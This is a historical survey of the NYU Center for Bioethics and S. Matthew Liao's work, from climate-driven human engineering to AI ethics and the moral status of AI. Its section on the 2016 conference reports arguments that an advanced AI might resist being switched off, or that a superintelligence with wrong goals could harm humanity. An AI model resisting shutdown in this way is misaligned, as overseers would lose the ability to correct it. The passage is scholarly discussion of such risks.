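# The NYU Center for Bioethics and its growing work on artificial intelligence, 2007 to 2026

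## The Center's founding, its place at NYU and its early work, 2007 to 2016

The NYU Center for Bioethics (the Center) is a teaching and research center at New York University. It opened in September 2007 and is now part of the university's School of Global Public Health (the School). Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, and the Center has included environmental questions from the start. Under its director, the philosopher S. Matthew Liao, the Center has also taken up AI ethics, the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence, who is responsible for its harms, and whether AI systems matter morally.

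A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Digital minds are possible AI systems with consciousness, sentience or other mental features that would give them moral status.

### The founding

The Center began with a professorship endowed by the psychiatrist Arthur Zitrin, and its founding aims did not include AI. Zitrin took his medical degree at NYU in 1945, joined its medical faculty in 1949 and directed psychiatry at Bellevue Hospital from 1955 to 1968, according to the NYU Medical Archives. He also spent more than 40 years promoting ethics teaching at the medical center. The Faculty Lounge's *Dr. Arthur Zitrin (1918-2019)* (2019) recounts that in the early 2000s he led a campaign to bar physicians from giving lethal injections to condemned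 prisoners. Courts rejected his position, but the American Medical Association later adopted it.

The founding director was William Ruddick, an NYU philosopher who also held the Zitrin chair. He had worked on medical ethics for decades. In 1980 he edited a volume on philosophers in medical centers, and he wrote papers on parenthood, on hope and deception, and on whether doctors undertreat pain.

With further support from NYU's Faculty of Arts and Science, the Center set out to do research, hold public events and offer a master's degree. The NYU School of Global Public Health's *Center for Bioethics* gives the degree's full name as "Bioethics: Life, Health, and Environment". Students could choose a health or environment track, and their teachers came from across the university. The School's *Master of Arts in Bioethics* page describes the program as one of the first in the world to combine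 medical and environmental ethics.

The pairing needed some defense, since most bioethicists at the time worked on patients, doctors and research subjects. Ruddick and the philosopher Lori Gruen defended it in a 2009 paper on the "common causes and grounds" of the two fields. The NYU Center for Bioethics' *William Ruddick* (2018) describes the paper as a rationale both for the degree and for the Center's collaboration with NYU's environmental studies center. Environmental ethics covers animals, species and ecosystems, so students in the program had to ask early on what besides human beings matters morally.

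### From Arts and Science to public health

NYU had no school of public health when the Center opened, though it had offered a university-wide master's degree in the subject since 2006. According to the NYU School of Global Public Health's *The History of Public Health at NYU*, the university merged that degree with a similar one from its Steinhardt school in 2011 to form the Global Institute of Public Health. The trustees approved a College of Global Public Health in 2015. In 2019 the college won full accreditation from the Council on Education for Public Health and took its present name. In 2020 the School moved to 708 Broadway, where the Center has its office on the sixth floor.

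The Center's own move is harder to date. The School's history lists the Center's transfer from Arts and Science to the institute under 2013 to 2016, along with state approval of several new departments. It gives no exact year, nor do NYU's other accounts of the Center. A date between 2013 and 2015 seems most likely, since the history names the institute as the destination and the college came into being in 2015. This fits with the Center's spring 2012 conference, where the dean of Arts and Science gave the opening remarks. The NYU Center for Bioethics' *Welcoming*, a recording from the conference, credits the Graduate School of Arts and Science with financial support.

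NYU has a second bioethics group, which outsiders can easily confuse with the Center. Arthur Caplan, probably the better-known bioethicist in the American press, founded the Division of Medical Ethics in 2012 and led it for many years. The division is part of the Department of Population Health at NYU Langone Health, the university's medical center. It works mostly on clinical subjects, such as transplants, vaccine policy, the design of drug trials and patients' access to experimental treatments. NYU Langone Health's *Division of Medical Ethics* lists the Center as a partner, and the division's staff also teach in the School, but the two groups have separate leaders and belong to different parts of the university. The Center's contact page gives a different telephone number for anyone trying to reach Caplan.

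### Liao's route to the directorship

Liao moved from Taiwan to Cincinnati with his family in the early 1980s and graduated from Princeton in 1994. His NYU School of Global Public Health profile, *S. Matthew Liao*, lists the degree as politics, though he described it as philosophy in a newspaper interview. He then earned a doctorate in philosophy at Oxford with a thesis on children's rights. In *Message from the Director*, Liao says the rest of his career grew out of that thesis, as children's rights led him to questions about reproduction and then to emerging technologies.

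Scientific American's *Stories by S. Matthew Liao* lists fellowships for Liao at Princeton's University Center for Human Values in 2003–2004 and at Johns Hopkins from 2004 to 2006, with a visiting post at Georgetown. From 2006 to 2009 he was back at Oxford as deputy director of a program on the ethics of the new biosciences. He then moved to NYU, where he became the Center's associate director and ran the master's program.

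NYU's pages list Liao's posts there but not when he took them up. The program for the Center's spring 2012 conference, the NYU Center for Bioethics' *2012 Bioethics Conference* (2011), still lists Ruddick as director and Liao as associate director. The only source for exact dates is a copied job history in *Matthew Liao has/had a position (Director Bioethics Program) at New York University*, an entry on LittleSis, a public database of influential people. According to that entry, Liao directed the bioethics program from January 2012 and became both Center director and Arthur Zitrin Professor in September 2016. Press descriptions from late 2012 are consistent with the January 2012 date. The September 2016 date is less certain, because an undated NYU caption that mentions a book he published in 2016 lists him as director and associate professor, without the Zitrin chair. He may therefore have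 been running the Center for some time before he held the chair. Either way, he was running it by about the time of its first AI conference, in 2016.

### A child's right to be loved

Liao turned his early interest in children into a book, *The Right to Be Loved* (2015). Its argument rests on what he calls the fundamental conditions approach, the view that human rights protect whatever people need to pursue a good life. He offers this approach as an alternative to theories that ground rights in agency (the ability to choose and act) or in a list of capabilities.

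Liao identifies the conditions people need to pursue a good life, then works out who owes what. He argues that people need their bodies to function adequately, and that this gives them rights to nutrition, basic health care and basic education. In his view, every able person owes something toward these, as do governments, foundations and corporations. He argues that love is also one of the conditions, because children need it to grow into people who can pursue a good life. He concludes that two people who are not a couple should be able to adopt a child together.

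### Altering memories

By 2012 Liao was describing himself as a neuroethicist, someone who studies the moral questions that brain science raises. Memory was one of his main subjects. In a Princeton Alumni Weekly interview, *Neuroethicist Matthew Liao ’94 ponders the consequences of new technologies*, he explained two ways a drug might change what a person remembers. Propranolol, a beta-blocker, dampens a memory's emotional force by interfering with consolidation, the memory's passage from short-term to long-term storage. An experimental compound called ZIP works later, by blocking the brain from rebuilding a memory when a person recalls it.

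Researchers had tried the drug ZIP on mice that had learned to avoid a zone where they got a shock. The treated mice kept walking back into the zone. The researchers also taught mice a maze, to test whether the drug could erase the memory of the shocks without erasing the memory of the maze.

In a *New York Times* interview, *Studying Ethical Questions as the Brain's Black Box Is Unlocked* (Dreifus, 2012), Liao said that whether doctors should give such drugs to traumatized soldiers depends on the soldier. He thought that erasing a memory can affect who a person takes themselves to be, and that this is a serious harm. He still considered it justified for someone whose memories are driving them to suicide, even if they go on to live with a false picture of their past. But he opposed giving the drug to every soldier who goes into battle. "You need memory for a conscience," he said, and soldiers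 without one might do terrible things.

How well this last argument applies depends on the drug. Liao spoke to the *Times* about soldiers having their memories wiped out, but he told the Princeton magazine that propranolol leaves the memory in place and weakens the feeling. A soldier who remembers what happened can still examine his conscience about it. Liao could reply that the feeling is the important part, since he also worried about drugs that blunt people's sympathy for one another.

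### Modifying people to slow climate change

The work that made Liao widely known, and for a while notorious, came out in early 2012. Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012), in *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, proposed that people might change their own biology so as to do less damage to the climate. His co-authors, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache, were both at Oxford. They offered four main examples:

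- a skin patch, like a nicotine patch, that would make the wearer mildly intolerant of red meat;
- smaller children, through embryo selection or hormone treatment;
- drugs that improve cognition, on the evidence that birth rates fall as education and cognitive ability rise;
- drugs such as the hormone oxytocin, to increase altruism and empathy.

In its case for smaller people, the paper noted that weight rises with the cube of height, so a modest loss of height reduces mass a good deal. It calculated that if the average American were 15 cm shorter, body mass would fall by 23% for men and 25% for women, and the energy a resting body needs would fall by 15% and 18%.

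They concluded only that human engineering "deserves consideration", not that anyone should adopt these measures. They argued that carbon markets and changes in behavior look insufficient, which is why serious people discuss geoengineering, such as putting mirrors in space. Human engineering would act on one consenting person at a time, often with techniques that clinics already use, so its risks are better known and easier to contain. Anyone willing to consider geoengineering, they reasoned, should therefore consider human engineering too. They added that it could widen people's choices. Under a fixed emissions allowance per family, parents could choose between a few large children and a larger number of small ones.

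The public reaction was hostile. Slate's *What if genetic engineering could stop climate change* (2012) reported that the environmentalist Bill McKibben had called the proposals the worst climate solutions of all time, and that others had accused the researchers of eugenics. Sandberg admitted that while writing he had felt he was "to some extent trolling". Roache defended the exercise, arguing that people should reject an idea because it cannot work or costs too much, not because it seems unappealing at first glance.

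Critics soon argued that human engineering could not work or would cost too much. Gizmodo pointed out that researchers had linked 697 genes to height, which makes selecting embryos for it very hard, and that nobody can control how severe an induced meat allergy will be. According to The Ethics Centre's *Matthew Liao*, the philosopher Greg Bognar objected that the climate benefit of generations of shorter people would take a long time to build up, while people now alive would have to start paying for smaller homes, vehicles and workplaces. *On the limited appeal of human engineering* (2014) added that every known way of reducing height seems to have highly undesirable consequences, and that Liao and his co-authors gave no ethical framework for weighing them.

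A more damaging objection concerns the promise that modification would be voluntary. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas*, a reply to the paper, treats climate change as a game with *n* players, in which each player who cooperates bears a burden *p*. If at least *m* players cooperate, where *m* is slightly less than *n*, everyone receives a benefit *x*, whether or not they cooperated. Each player therefore does better by not cooperating, except in the rare case where that player's choice brings the total up to *m*. If at least *m* people volunteer for modification, the plan works but is unjust, because the volunteers bear the burden for everybody else. With fewer than *m*, the volunteers bear the burden and nobody receives the benefit. The only way to avoid both outcomes is compulsion, which the original paper had ruled out.

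The dilemma depends on *p* being a real burden, and Liao and his co-authors had partly answered it by arguing that some modifications would be worth having anyway, since sharper thinking is good in itself and eating less red meat is good for health. James Fanciullo later built on a similar thought in *Human Enhancement and the Proper Response to Climate Change*, which argues that the strongest reason to consider enhancements is that they could bring people's own interests into line with protecting the climate. This reasoning supports the meat patch more easily than it supports having smaller children. Liao and his co-authors cited evidence that taller people do better in their careers, so a parent who chose a short child would be imposing a disadvantage on someone who had not agreed to it.

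In *Bioethics in Catastrophe?*, the philosopher Melinda Hall (2015) pressed this point about consent, noting that the proposal most likely to work, having smaller children, is involuntary for the children. She also objected to lowering birth rates by enhancing women's cognition, which she thought overlooked poverty and other structural causes. More broadly, she argued that talk of catastrophe makes troubling proposals look reasonable and hides what they imply about disabled people's lives.

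The Center also held a conference that spring that covered the fourth proposal, making people more altruistic. "The Moral Brain" ran from March 30 to April 1, 2012, in two parts. The Center and Duke University's Kenan Institute for Ethics organized the part on what a decade of brain imaging had taught philosophers about moral judgment. The other part covered whether science could improve moral behavior. A Yale bioethics center and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies organized that part, and the Center only hosted it.

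### The questions that returned with AI

Some of this work was already close to AI. In the 2012 *Times* interview, Liao extended the question about personal identity from soldiers and propranolol to computers. He asked whether the employee, the employer or the manufacturer would own the memories on a chip in an employee's brain, and noted that some people already regard their phones as extensions of their minds.

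He was also planning a conference on "borderline consciousness". In a 2010 study, scientists had concluded from brain scans that some patients in a vegetative state could answer yes-or-no questions, though they showed no outward response. Anyone who asks whether an AI system is conscious must also judge from indirect signs. The patients are the easier case because they have human brains, which are known to support consciousness.

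Liao's work on AI took up a theme from his earlier work on enhancement. He and his co-authors had asked whether a drug could make people behave better, and in 2022 he co-wrote a paper on using the study of human moral judgment to help engineer ethical AI systems. His theory of rights carried over to AI most directly. In 2019 he applied it to the genetic design of children, starting from the premises that human beings have equal moral status and have rights to the fundamental conditions for pursuing a good life. A year later he asked what it would take for an AI to be a rightholder, a being with rights of its own, and answered that the physical basis for moral agency would be enough.

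## The first AI conference, AI in health care and an edited book, 2016 to 2023

Liao had raised the question of AI rightholders four years earlier at the Center's first conference on AI, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," held at NYU on October 14 and 15, 2016. He organized it with Ned Block and David Chalmers, NYU philosophers known for their work on consciousness.

The Center hosted the event with NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. NYU Center for Bioethics' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the Center as host "in conjunction with" the other center, while NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) names the consciousness center first. The consciousness center seems to have done more of the practical work. According to PhilEvents' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), people registered through its website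 and sent their papers and questions to its email address.

### The 2016 conference

The organizers divided the subject by time frame. AI systems already in use, such as those that classify people, raise questions about privacy and bias. In the near term, autonomous vehicles and weapons raise questions about safety and about who is responsible for harm. In the long term, AI with human-level general intelligence might itself have moral status. The organizers planned to discuss mostly the shorter-term issues on Friday and the longer-term ones on Saturday. Admission was free. The rooms seated 452 people on Friday and 315 on Saturday, and overflow rooms showed a live stream.

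The final program (NYU, 2016) mostly follows this plan. On Friday, Peter Asaro spoke on autonomous weapons, Kate Devlin on sex robots, and Vasant Dhar on how data from cars could help settle who is liable for an accident without much loss of privacy. But Friday opened with a long-term subject, when Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, described an ideal political path to general AI and some more practical approximations of it. Saturday's speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman sat on the closing panel.

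The sharpest disagreement was over whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist at Facebook and NYU, gave a talk called "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" The science writer John Horgan reports in Scientific American's *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?* that LeCun said even the most praised deep-learning programs cannot really learn on their own, because they need people to tell them whether they are right. LeCun had made a broader case that February in a half-joking Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He called an AI takeover extremely unlikely because it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, and compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

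Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knows how to engineer a general AI well. He thought debates about who will control one were beside the point until someone can make it reliably do what its builders intend, which is hard even when they have chosen a sensible task. In a longer version of the talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether anyone could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to safely move one strawberry onto a plate. One difficulty is that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

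LeCun's comparison works only if AI has something like brakes that a careful engineer would know to install. Yudkowsky denied that it does, so pointing to engineers' good sense does not answer him. LeCun's remark about feedback is a better reason to think the danger was far off in 2016 than to think it would never come.

On Saturday, Russell called for the whole field to turn toward "provably beneficial" systems. He later argued over the same issue with LeCun and others in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One objection was that a robot that killed people to protect its off switch would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to protect it. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2+2 is 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3.

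The philosopher Steve Petersen accepted much of Bostrom's picture but argued from it to a more hopeful conclusion. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe people out because it wanted their resources. Petersen argued that nobody can program a complex final goal directly, so the system must work out what its goals are, which requires reasoning about values. Software minds can also copy themselves and swap memories, so there would be no sharp line between one such mind and another, or between their goals. A system that recognized this would lean toward impartiality. Petersen concluded that a system that works out its own aims while taking other minds' aims seriously is probably already reasoning ethically, and that a superintelligence would do this very well.

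The weak step in the argument is the one to impartiality. The boundaries blur between programs that can merge and copy each other, but people can do neither, so a system could be impartial among software minds and still leave human beings out. Bostrom has also argued in an essay that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) lists that essay among the readings for his talk.

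Another dispute was about whether a machine could learn morality from people. The philosopher Peter Railton thought it could, noting that AI systems had learned to recognize objects and use grammar without anyone building in the rules, and that infants seem to learn in a similar way. He therefore proposed building robots with a capacity for moral learning, including something like empathy. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, was suspicious of the engineers' new term for the task, "value alignment". He admitted that moral philosophy had failed to produce a clear procedure for making moral judgments, but he wanted engineers to consider what they would lose by giving up the language of ethics. From the audience, the philosopher Thomas Nagel warned that people still disagreed deeply about ethics after thousands of years of inquiry.

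The session on moral status came closest to the Center's older work. John Basl and Ronald Sandler proposed committees to protect AI research subjects, much like those that review research on human beings. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that designers should avoid making AI whose moral status is unclear. Kahneman pointed out that all such proposals face a problem, because nobody knows how matter produces consciousness, and people are less confident that something is conscious the less it resembles them.

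Horgan concluded that worries about superintelligence were too hypothetical to take seriously. He wanted more attention to the gap between what ordinary citizens want and what the companies and agencies building AI want.

### The 2019 workshop on health care

On April 26, 2019, the Center held its next event on AI, a one-day workshop on AI in health care. The topic was closer to the Center's usual subject, and this time the Center was the only host. Of the eight speakers, only Liao and Francesca Rossi of IBM had also spoken in 2016. According to the schedule in NYU Center for Bioethics' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare*, Tina Eliassi-Rad spoke on justice in machine learning, Serena Yeung on "ambient intelligence" in health-care spaces and Alex John London on accountability. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether a moral AI should help decide who gets a kidney. The law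 professor Glenn Cohen covered legal issues, and the bioethicist Effy Vayena covered safeguards in patient care.

The workshop started from a conflict between medical AI and medical ethics. The systems need a great deal of personal health data and reach their answers in ways that are hard or impossible to follow, while medical ethics requires fairness, consent and privacy. The NYU Center for Bioethics (2019) turned each of these requirements into a question for the speakers.

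Liao later used an example that connects these questions. A deep-learning system predicts a 70% chance that a patient named Jay has a tumor that will become malignant within five years, but gives no reason. Jay's doctor therefore cannot tell him whether the figure reflects his age, his history of cancer or something else. If Jay agrees to surgery because of the prediction, he may not have given informed consent. Whether he has depends on whether an explanation must identify causes or can rest on correlations, and on whether Jay must understand it himself or can rely on his doctor or an engineer to understand it.

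One response is that doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without fully understanding why they work. Liao thinks the comparison fails, because doctors have at least some idea of how such drugs cause their effects, while deep learning works by association. He cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel in a picture of a car led a system to classify it as a dog. But doctors rely on drugs largely because trials have shown that they work. Good evidence that the system is accurate for patients like Jay might reassure him more than an explanation would.

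But that evidence may not exist, because women, racial minorities and older people are less likely to take part in clinical trials. If Jay is 80 and the system was trained mainly on younger patients, the 70% could be badly wrong for him, and tests on younger patients would not reveal the error. Collecting more records from people his age could help, but it puts their privacy at risk. A London hospital trust once gave Google DeepMind the data of about 1.6 million patients to test a way of detecting kidney injury, without properly informing the patients.

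### The 2020 book

The conference also led to a book, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2020), edited by Liao, with seventeen essays in four parts. *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Massaguer Gómez's review in a Spanish ethics journal, lists thirty contributors. Fourteen of them had been on the 2016 program, and they wrote or co-wrote thirteen of the chapters.

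| Part of the book | Authors on the 2016 program | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Building Ethics into Machines | Railton, Rossi, Wolfram | Kamm, Bonnefon, Shariff, Rahwan, Loreggia, Mattei, Venable |
| The Near Future of AI | Asaro, Devlin | James, O'Neil, Gunn |
| The Long-Term Impact of Superintelligence | Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky, Wallach, Petersen | Dafoe, Flynn, Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Vallor |
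| Artificial Intelligence, Consciousness and Moral Status | Schneider, Schwitzgebel, Garza, Liao | none |

Several chapters continued arguments from the conference. Railton again defended moral learning, while Rossi and her co-authors argued that people should set an AI system's priorities in advance. Russell proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have less reason to resist being switched off. Wallach and Shannon Vallor stated Wallach's worry about alignment more exactly, writing that people's behavior may reveal what they prefer but cannot show what is right or just. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) extended their two design principles to four in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. Liao contributed a chapter on the moral status of AI.

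The chapters on near-term issues made more concrete proposals. Aaron James recommended a basic income as a precaution against mass unemployment. Asaro argued that a machine that decides to kill a person violates that person's dignity, no matter how accurate it is, because it cannot understand the value of a life. Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn offered a method for weighing the interests of everyone an AI system affects.

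Reviewers admired Liao's long introduction but disagreed about who should read the rest. Massaguer Gómez found many chapters isolated from one another and recommended the book for deeper study, not as a first introduction. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, called the book a landmark and thought it would be approachable and fun in courses. He singled out Railton's chapter and one by Frances Kamm, who had been in the audience in 2016. Kamm explained how the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway trolley, differs from the decisions that designers of driverless cars face.

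Symons thought the near-term part was the book's most serious weakness because it has no chapter on privacy, bias, fairness or explainability. Massaguer Gómez also regretted the lack of a chapter on surveillance, though the publisher's description lists surveillance algorithms among the book's topics. Both criticisms are fair, and the gap is surprising because the organizers themselves had named privacy and bias in 2016 as the problems that AI already raised. Dhar spoke on privacy at the conference but did not contribute to the book. LeCun did not contribute either, so the part on superintelligence lacks the conference's best-known skeptic. The Center had discussed bias, explanation and privacy at its 2019 workshop, but only in relation to medicine.

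### A human-rights approach to medical AI

Liao returned to those medical questions in a 2023 paper in the journal *Topoi*. By then companies, governments and universities had published more than 80 ethical frameworks for AI. Many borrow four principles from medical ethics: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid undue harm and be just. In the paper's summary, Liao objects that the frameworks tend to be abstract and do not explain what justifies their recommendations or how to use them.

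Liao's alternative extends the fundamental conditions approach from his work on children. He describes a good life as one spent on basic activities such as close relationships, learning, creative work and play. To pursue these, all people need certain goods, such as food and water, certain capacities, such as thinking and directing their own lives, and social institutions that let them use those capacities. If the activities are fundamentally important, so are the means to them. Liao argues that people have rights to these means because rights give strong protection. A right puts duties on others, and other people's interests do not normally override it unless those interests are also protected by rights.

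Developers can then test any recommendation by asking whether it protects something people need to pursue a good life. Autonomy and avoiding harm both pass this test. Because autonomy passes, patients have a right to enough information and time to decide about an AI tool without pressure. A list of principles provides no such test, so developers can't use it to rule anything out.

Liao takes value alignment to mean that AI should learn values by observing people, and on that understanding it fails his test. He points out that some people admire racists, and that no AI should learn from them. He thinks AI should respect human beings as ends in themselves. His argument is close to what Wallach and Vallor had argued, but it does not apply to every form of alignment. Yudkowsky's notes for his 2016 talk describe a proposal to give a powerful AI the goals that people would mostly agree on if they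 knew as much and thought as fast as it did. That proposal does not require AI to copy how people behave now.

The paper's most practical advice for developers concerns algorithms that keep learning after doctors start using them. Liao favors "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, when an algorithm works inside the body or makes its own decisions, because a mistake could damage a patient's health or happen before anyone can stop it. A smart pill that chooses when to release a drug does both, a robot surgeon only makes decisions, and an implanted sensor that reports to a doctor only works inside the body. He does not extend the advice to a program that helps a radiologist read scans, which does neither. A locked algorithm can still improve through what he calls staggered learning, in which it learns in the background and developers check the changes before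 releasing a new locked version.

Locking keeps an algorithm from getting worse unnoticed, but it also preserves any bias the algorithm already has until the next version. Liao's argument for locking depends on the weaknesses deep learning had when he wrote, and he recommends it only for the time being.

The law professor Barbara Evans objected more broadly to rights-based rules for AI, though she was not writing about Liao. Evans (2023) argued in *Rules for Robots, and Why Medical AI Breaks Them* that requiring each patient's consent can bias the data that medical AI learns from, and so make health care less equal. She also doubted that general rules to protect human rights can be separated from the settings where people use AI.

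Liao has a good reply to the second point, since his advice changes with where an algorithm is used and how much it decides. The first is harder for him to answer. Suppose many patients refuse to share their records, and a diagnostic tool then works badly for people like them. His approach gives those who refuse a right to control their own lives and those the tool serves badly a right to basic health. His rule that rights normally override other interests cannot settle a conflict between two rights, and the paper offers no other way to settle it.

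Some lawyers have since shared Liao's dissatisfaction with lists of principles. In *Human rights and Artificial Intelligence in healthcare-related settings*, Molbæk-Steensig and Scheinin (2025) called the usual appeal to fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics "rather vague" and, like Liao, turned to human rights. Liao gave an online talk on a similar theme to the Division of Medical Ethics, NYU's other bioethics group. The talk was announced in the NYU Center for Bioethics' *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* for Monday, October 30, which suggests the year was 2023.

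### Racial bias and machine morality

The Center also brought these subjects to a wider public when, on November 15, 2022, it sponsored the William C. Stubing Memorial Lecture, "Are Robots Racist?", with the School and the Greenwall Foundation, which funds work in bioethics. The Center's events page, Celedonio's *Can and Should Machines Learn Morality?* (2023), describes the lecture as a conversation about AI, health care and racial equity. The speakers were Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who wrote *Race After Technology*, and the radio host Meghna Chakrabarti.

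In his 2023 paper, Liao cites an algorithm that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending on a patient as a measure of need. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients often spend less on care than white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than white patients who were just as sick.

On September 6, 2023, the computer scientist Yejin Choi spoke at the School's building about whether machines can and should learn morality. She planned to start with Delphi, an experimental system she described as trained to "(pretend to) reason" about everyday moral judgments. Delphi classifies "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as not good. Choi also asked whether AI can be safe without a basic sense of ethics, and whether aligning AI might conflict with the diversity of human values.

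Delphi is a test of something like the moral learning that Railton proposed in 2016, but it learns from written judgments, without the empathy and experience he thought important. Wallach and Vallor's objection applies to it directly, because predicting what people would call wrong does not show that those people are correct. Choi's word "pretend" suggests that she saw this problem.

Value Kaleidoscope, her later and in one way more modest project, models the values, rights and duties involved in a case, such as honesty and friendship when someone lies to protect a friend's feelings. This makes the conflict easier to see, but someone still has to decide which matters more.

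## Moral status and digital minds, 2020 to 2026

Liao developed his theory of rights to explain why human beings have them. The theory also implies that people may owe something to a machine that can really make moral judgments, if engineers ever build one.

### What makes someone a rightholder

On one common view, beings have rights because they are moral agents, able to tell right from wrong and act accordingly. Newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities are not moral agents, so on this view they have no rights. Another view gives rights to every member of the human species. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this speciesism, meaning that it favors one species without sufficient justification.

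Liao (2008), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, proposed a way to avoid both results. The *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published the paper in 2010. Its argument has four steps:

1. Some genes make moral agency possible, probably by building the brain and capacities such as rationality and empathy.
2. Virtually all human beings have these genes, active and working together, whether or not they ever become moral agents.
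3. Having these genes in this way is enough to make a being a rightholder.
4. It does not matter that the basis is genetic. A being made of other material is also a rightholder if it has something that works in a similar way, which Liao calls the physical basis for moral agency.

Liao gives no separate argument for the third step, because he doubts that anyone can defend a theory of rightholding without circular reasoning. The step's main attraction is that it gives rights to virtually all human beings without favoring them for being human.

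The theory covered AI from the start because of the fourth step. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) pointed out that his 2010 paper extended rights to "super artificial intelligent beings" with the required physical basis. He added that people who uploaded themselves to a computer could keep their moral status. His chapter "The Moral Status and Rights of Artificial Intelligence", in the 2020 book, later brought the theory to readers interested in AI.

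Having the basis for moral agency is different from having the potential for it. An infant with anencephaly, born without most of the brain, will never become a moral agent. Liao notes that the usual causes are environmental, such as a lack of folic acid, so the infant's genes for moral agency are probably intact. He makes a similar point about some inherited disorders in which a mutation leaves cells unable to process certain amino acids, which then build up and poison the brain. Many children with these disorders develop normally if they start a special diet soon after birth, which suggests that the mutation blocks the development of moral agency but leaves its genetic basis in place.

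### A newborn, a dog and an AI agent

A newborn easily passes Liao's test, which doesn't require knowing what the newborn feels or how it will develop. An embryo also passes, which makes the theory contentious within bioethics. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, links the status of early human life to disputes over abortion, stem cell research and unused embryos from fertility treatment.

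A dog very probably lacks the basis for moral agency. Liao gives the example of a turtle and a person crossing a road with traffic coming, when a rescuer has time to save only one. He thinks the rescuer ought to save the person, because the person is a rightholder and the turtle is not. The turtle's interests still count, but for less. Liao allows that animals might have rights on some other ground, because he claims only that the basis for moral agency is sufficient for rights, not that it is necessary. He also thinks great apes might have that basis.

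An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks for its user, is much harder to judge. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Even if they are right, this doesn't settle the question for Liao, because newborns also lack agency. He would need to know whether the system contains something that serves the same function as a newborn's genes.

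Nobody has identified those genes in humans either. People infer that a baby has them because babies normally grow into moral agents, but AI has no such track record. It is also unclear which part of an AI system would be the basis. It could be the trained network, or an untrained network that would become a moral agent with the right training. A newborn's genes count before the child has learned anything, so Liao would need a reason not to count the untrained network. His requirement that the parts be active and working together might exclude a model stored on a disk, but probably not one that is running.

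### Betsy and the lawnmower

In *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Grau argued that the theory covered both too few beings and too many. He imagined a girl named Betsy who is conscious but, because of radiation, can never become a moral agent. Doctors tell her parents that her genes for moral agency are intact but that other damage keeps them from working, so under the theory she is a rightholder. Months later, the doctors discover that they mixed up the test results and that Betsy is missing one of the genes, so she may not be a rightholder after all. Her mind is the same under either diagnosis. Grau objected that something as important as a child's rights should not depend on a detail like this.

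Liao replied that Betsy could have rights on other grounds, and that a being without such a gene might not be human at all. He also argued that a similar example counts against Grau's view that all human beings have rights because they are human. If a girl named Carin turned out to lack a gene that she needed to belong to the human species, her parents would get the same bad news.

This weakens Grau's argument less than it first seems to. He was using the everyday idea of a human being, not a genetic definition, and most people would still consider Carin human whatever her test results. Liao fairly asked Grau to explain the everyday idea. But Liao did not explain what other grounds would protect Betsy, so her case remains a problem for him.

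Grau's other main example was a permanently damaged lawnmower with hardware and software that work like the genes for moral agency. It cannot feel or act and never will. On Liao's theory it would still be a rightholder, and other things being equal it would matter more than a whale. Liao answered that the damage confuses the issue, because people who doubt that the lawnmower has rights may only doubt that beings so badly damaged have them. He was happy to say that the machine, if undamaged, could matter more than a turtle.

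But the machine in the example has to be permanently broken. Liao's theory differs from its rivals in giving rights to beings that can never become moral agents, so such a machine is a fair test of it.

Grau argued that the theory was wrong about what matters, because people value the physical basis for moral agency for normally producing moral agency, and so moral agency is what really matters. Liao replied that something can be very important even if it is valuable only as a means, as water is, and that some things, like a game of tennis, are valuable both as a means and for their own sake. The comparison with water is weak, because water is important for what it does, and the code in a broken lawnmower does nothing for anyone. Liao needs the physical basis to be valuable for its own sake, but he declined to argue that it is.

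Grau wanted Liao to accept speciesism. Liao refused because he thought that belonging to a species, like belonging to a race, is a purely biological relation and so a poor basis for moral status. Grau later made a similar argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), which defends the philosopher Bernard Williams against the charge of underestimating how much speciesism resembles racism.

None of this counts against giving rights to an AI that is a moral agent. Grau allowed that a machine might qualify for rights without being human, and he found machine rights most plausible when the machine could exercise moral agency.

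### Whether an AI must be able to feel

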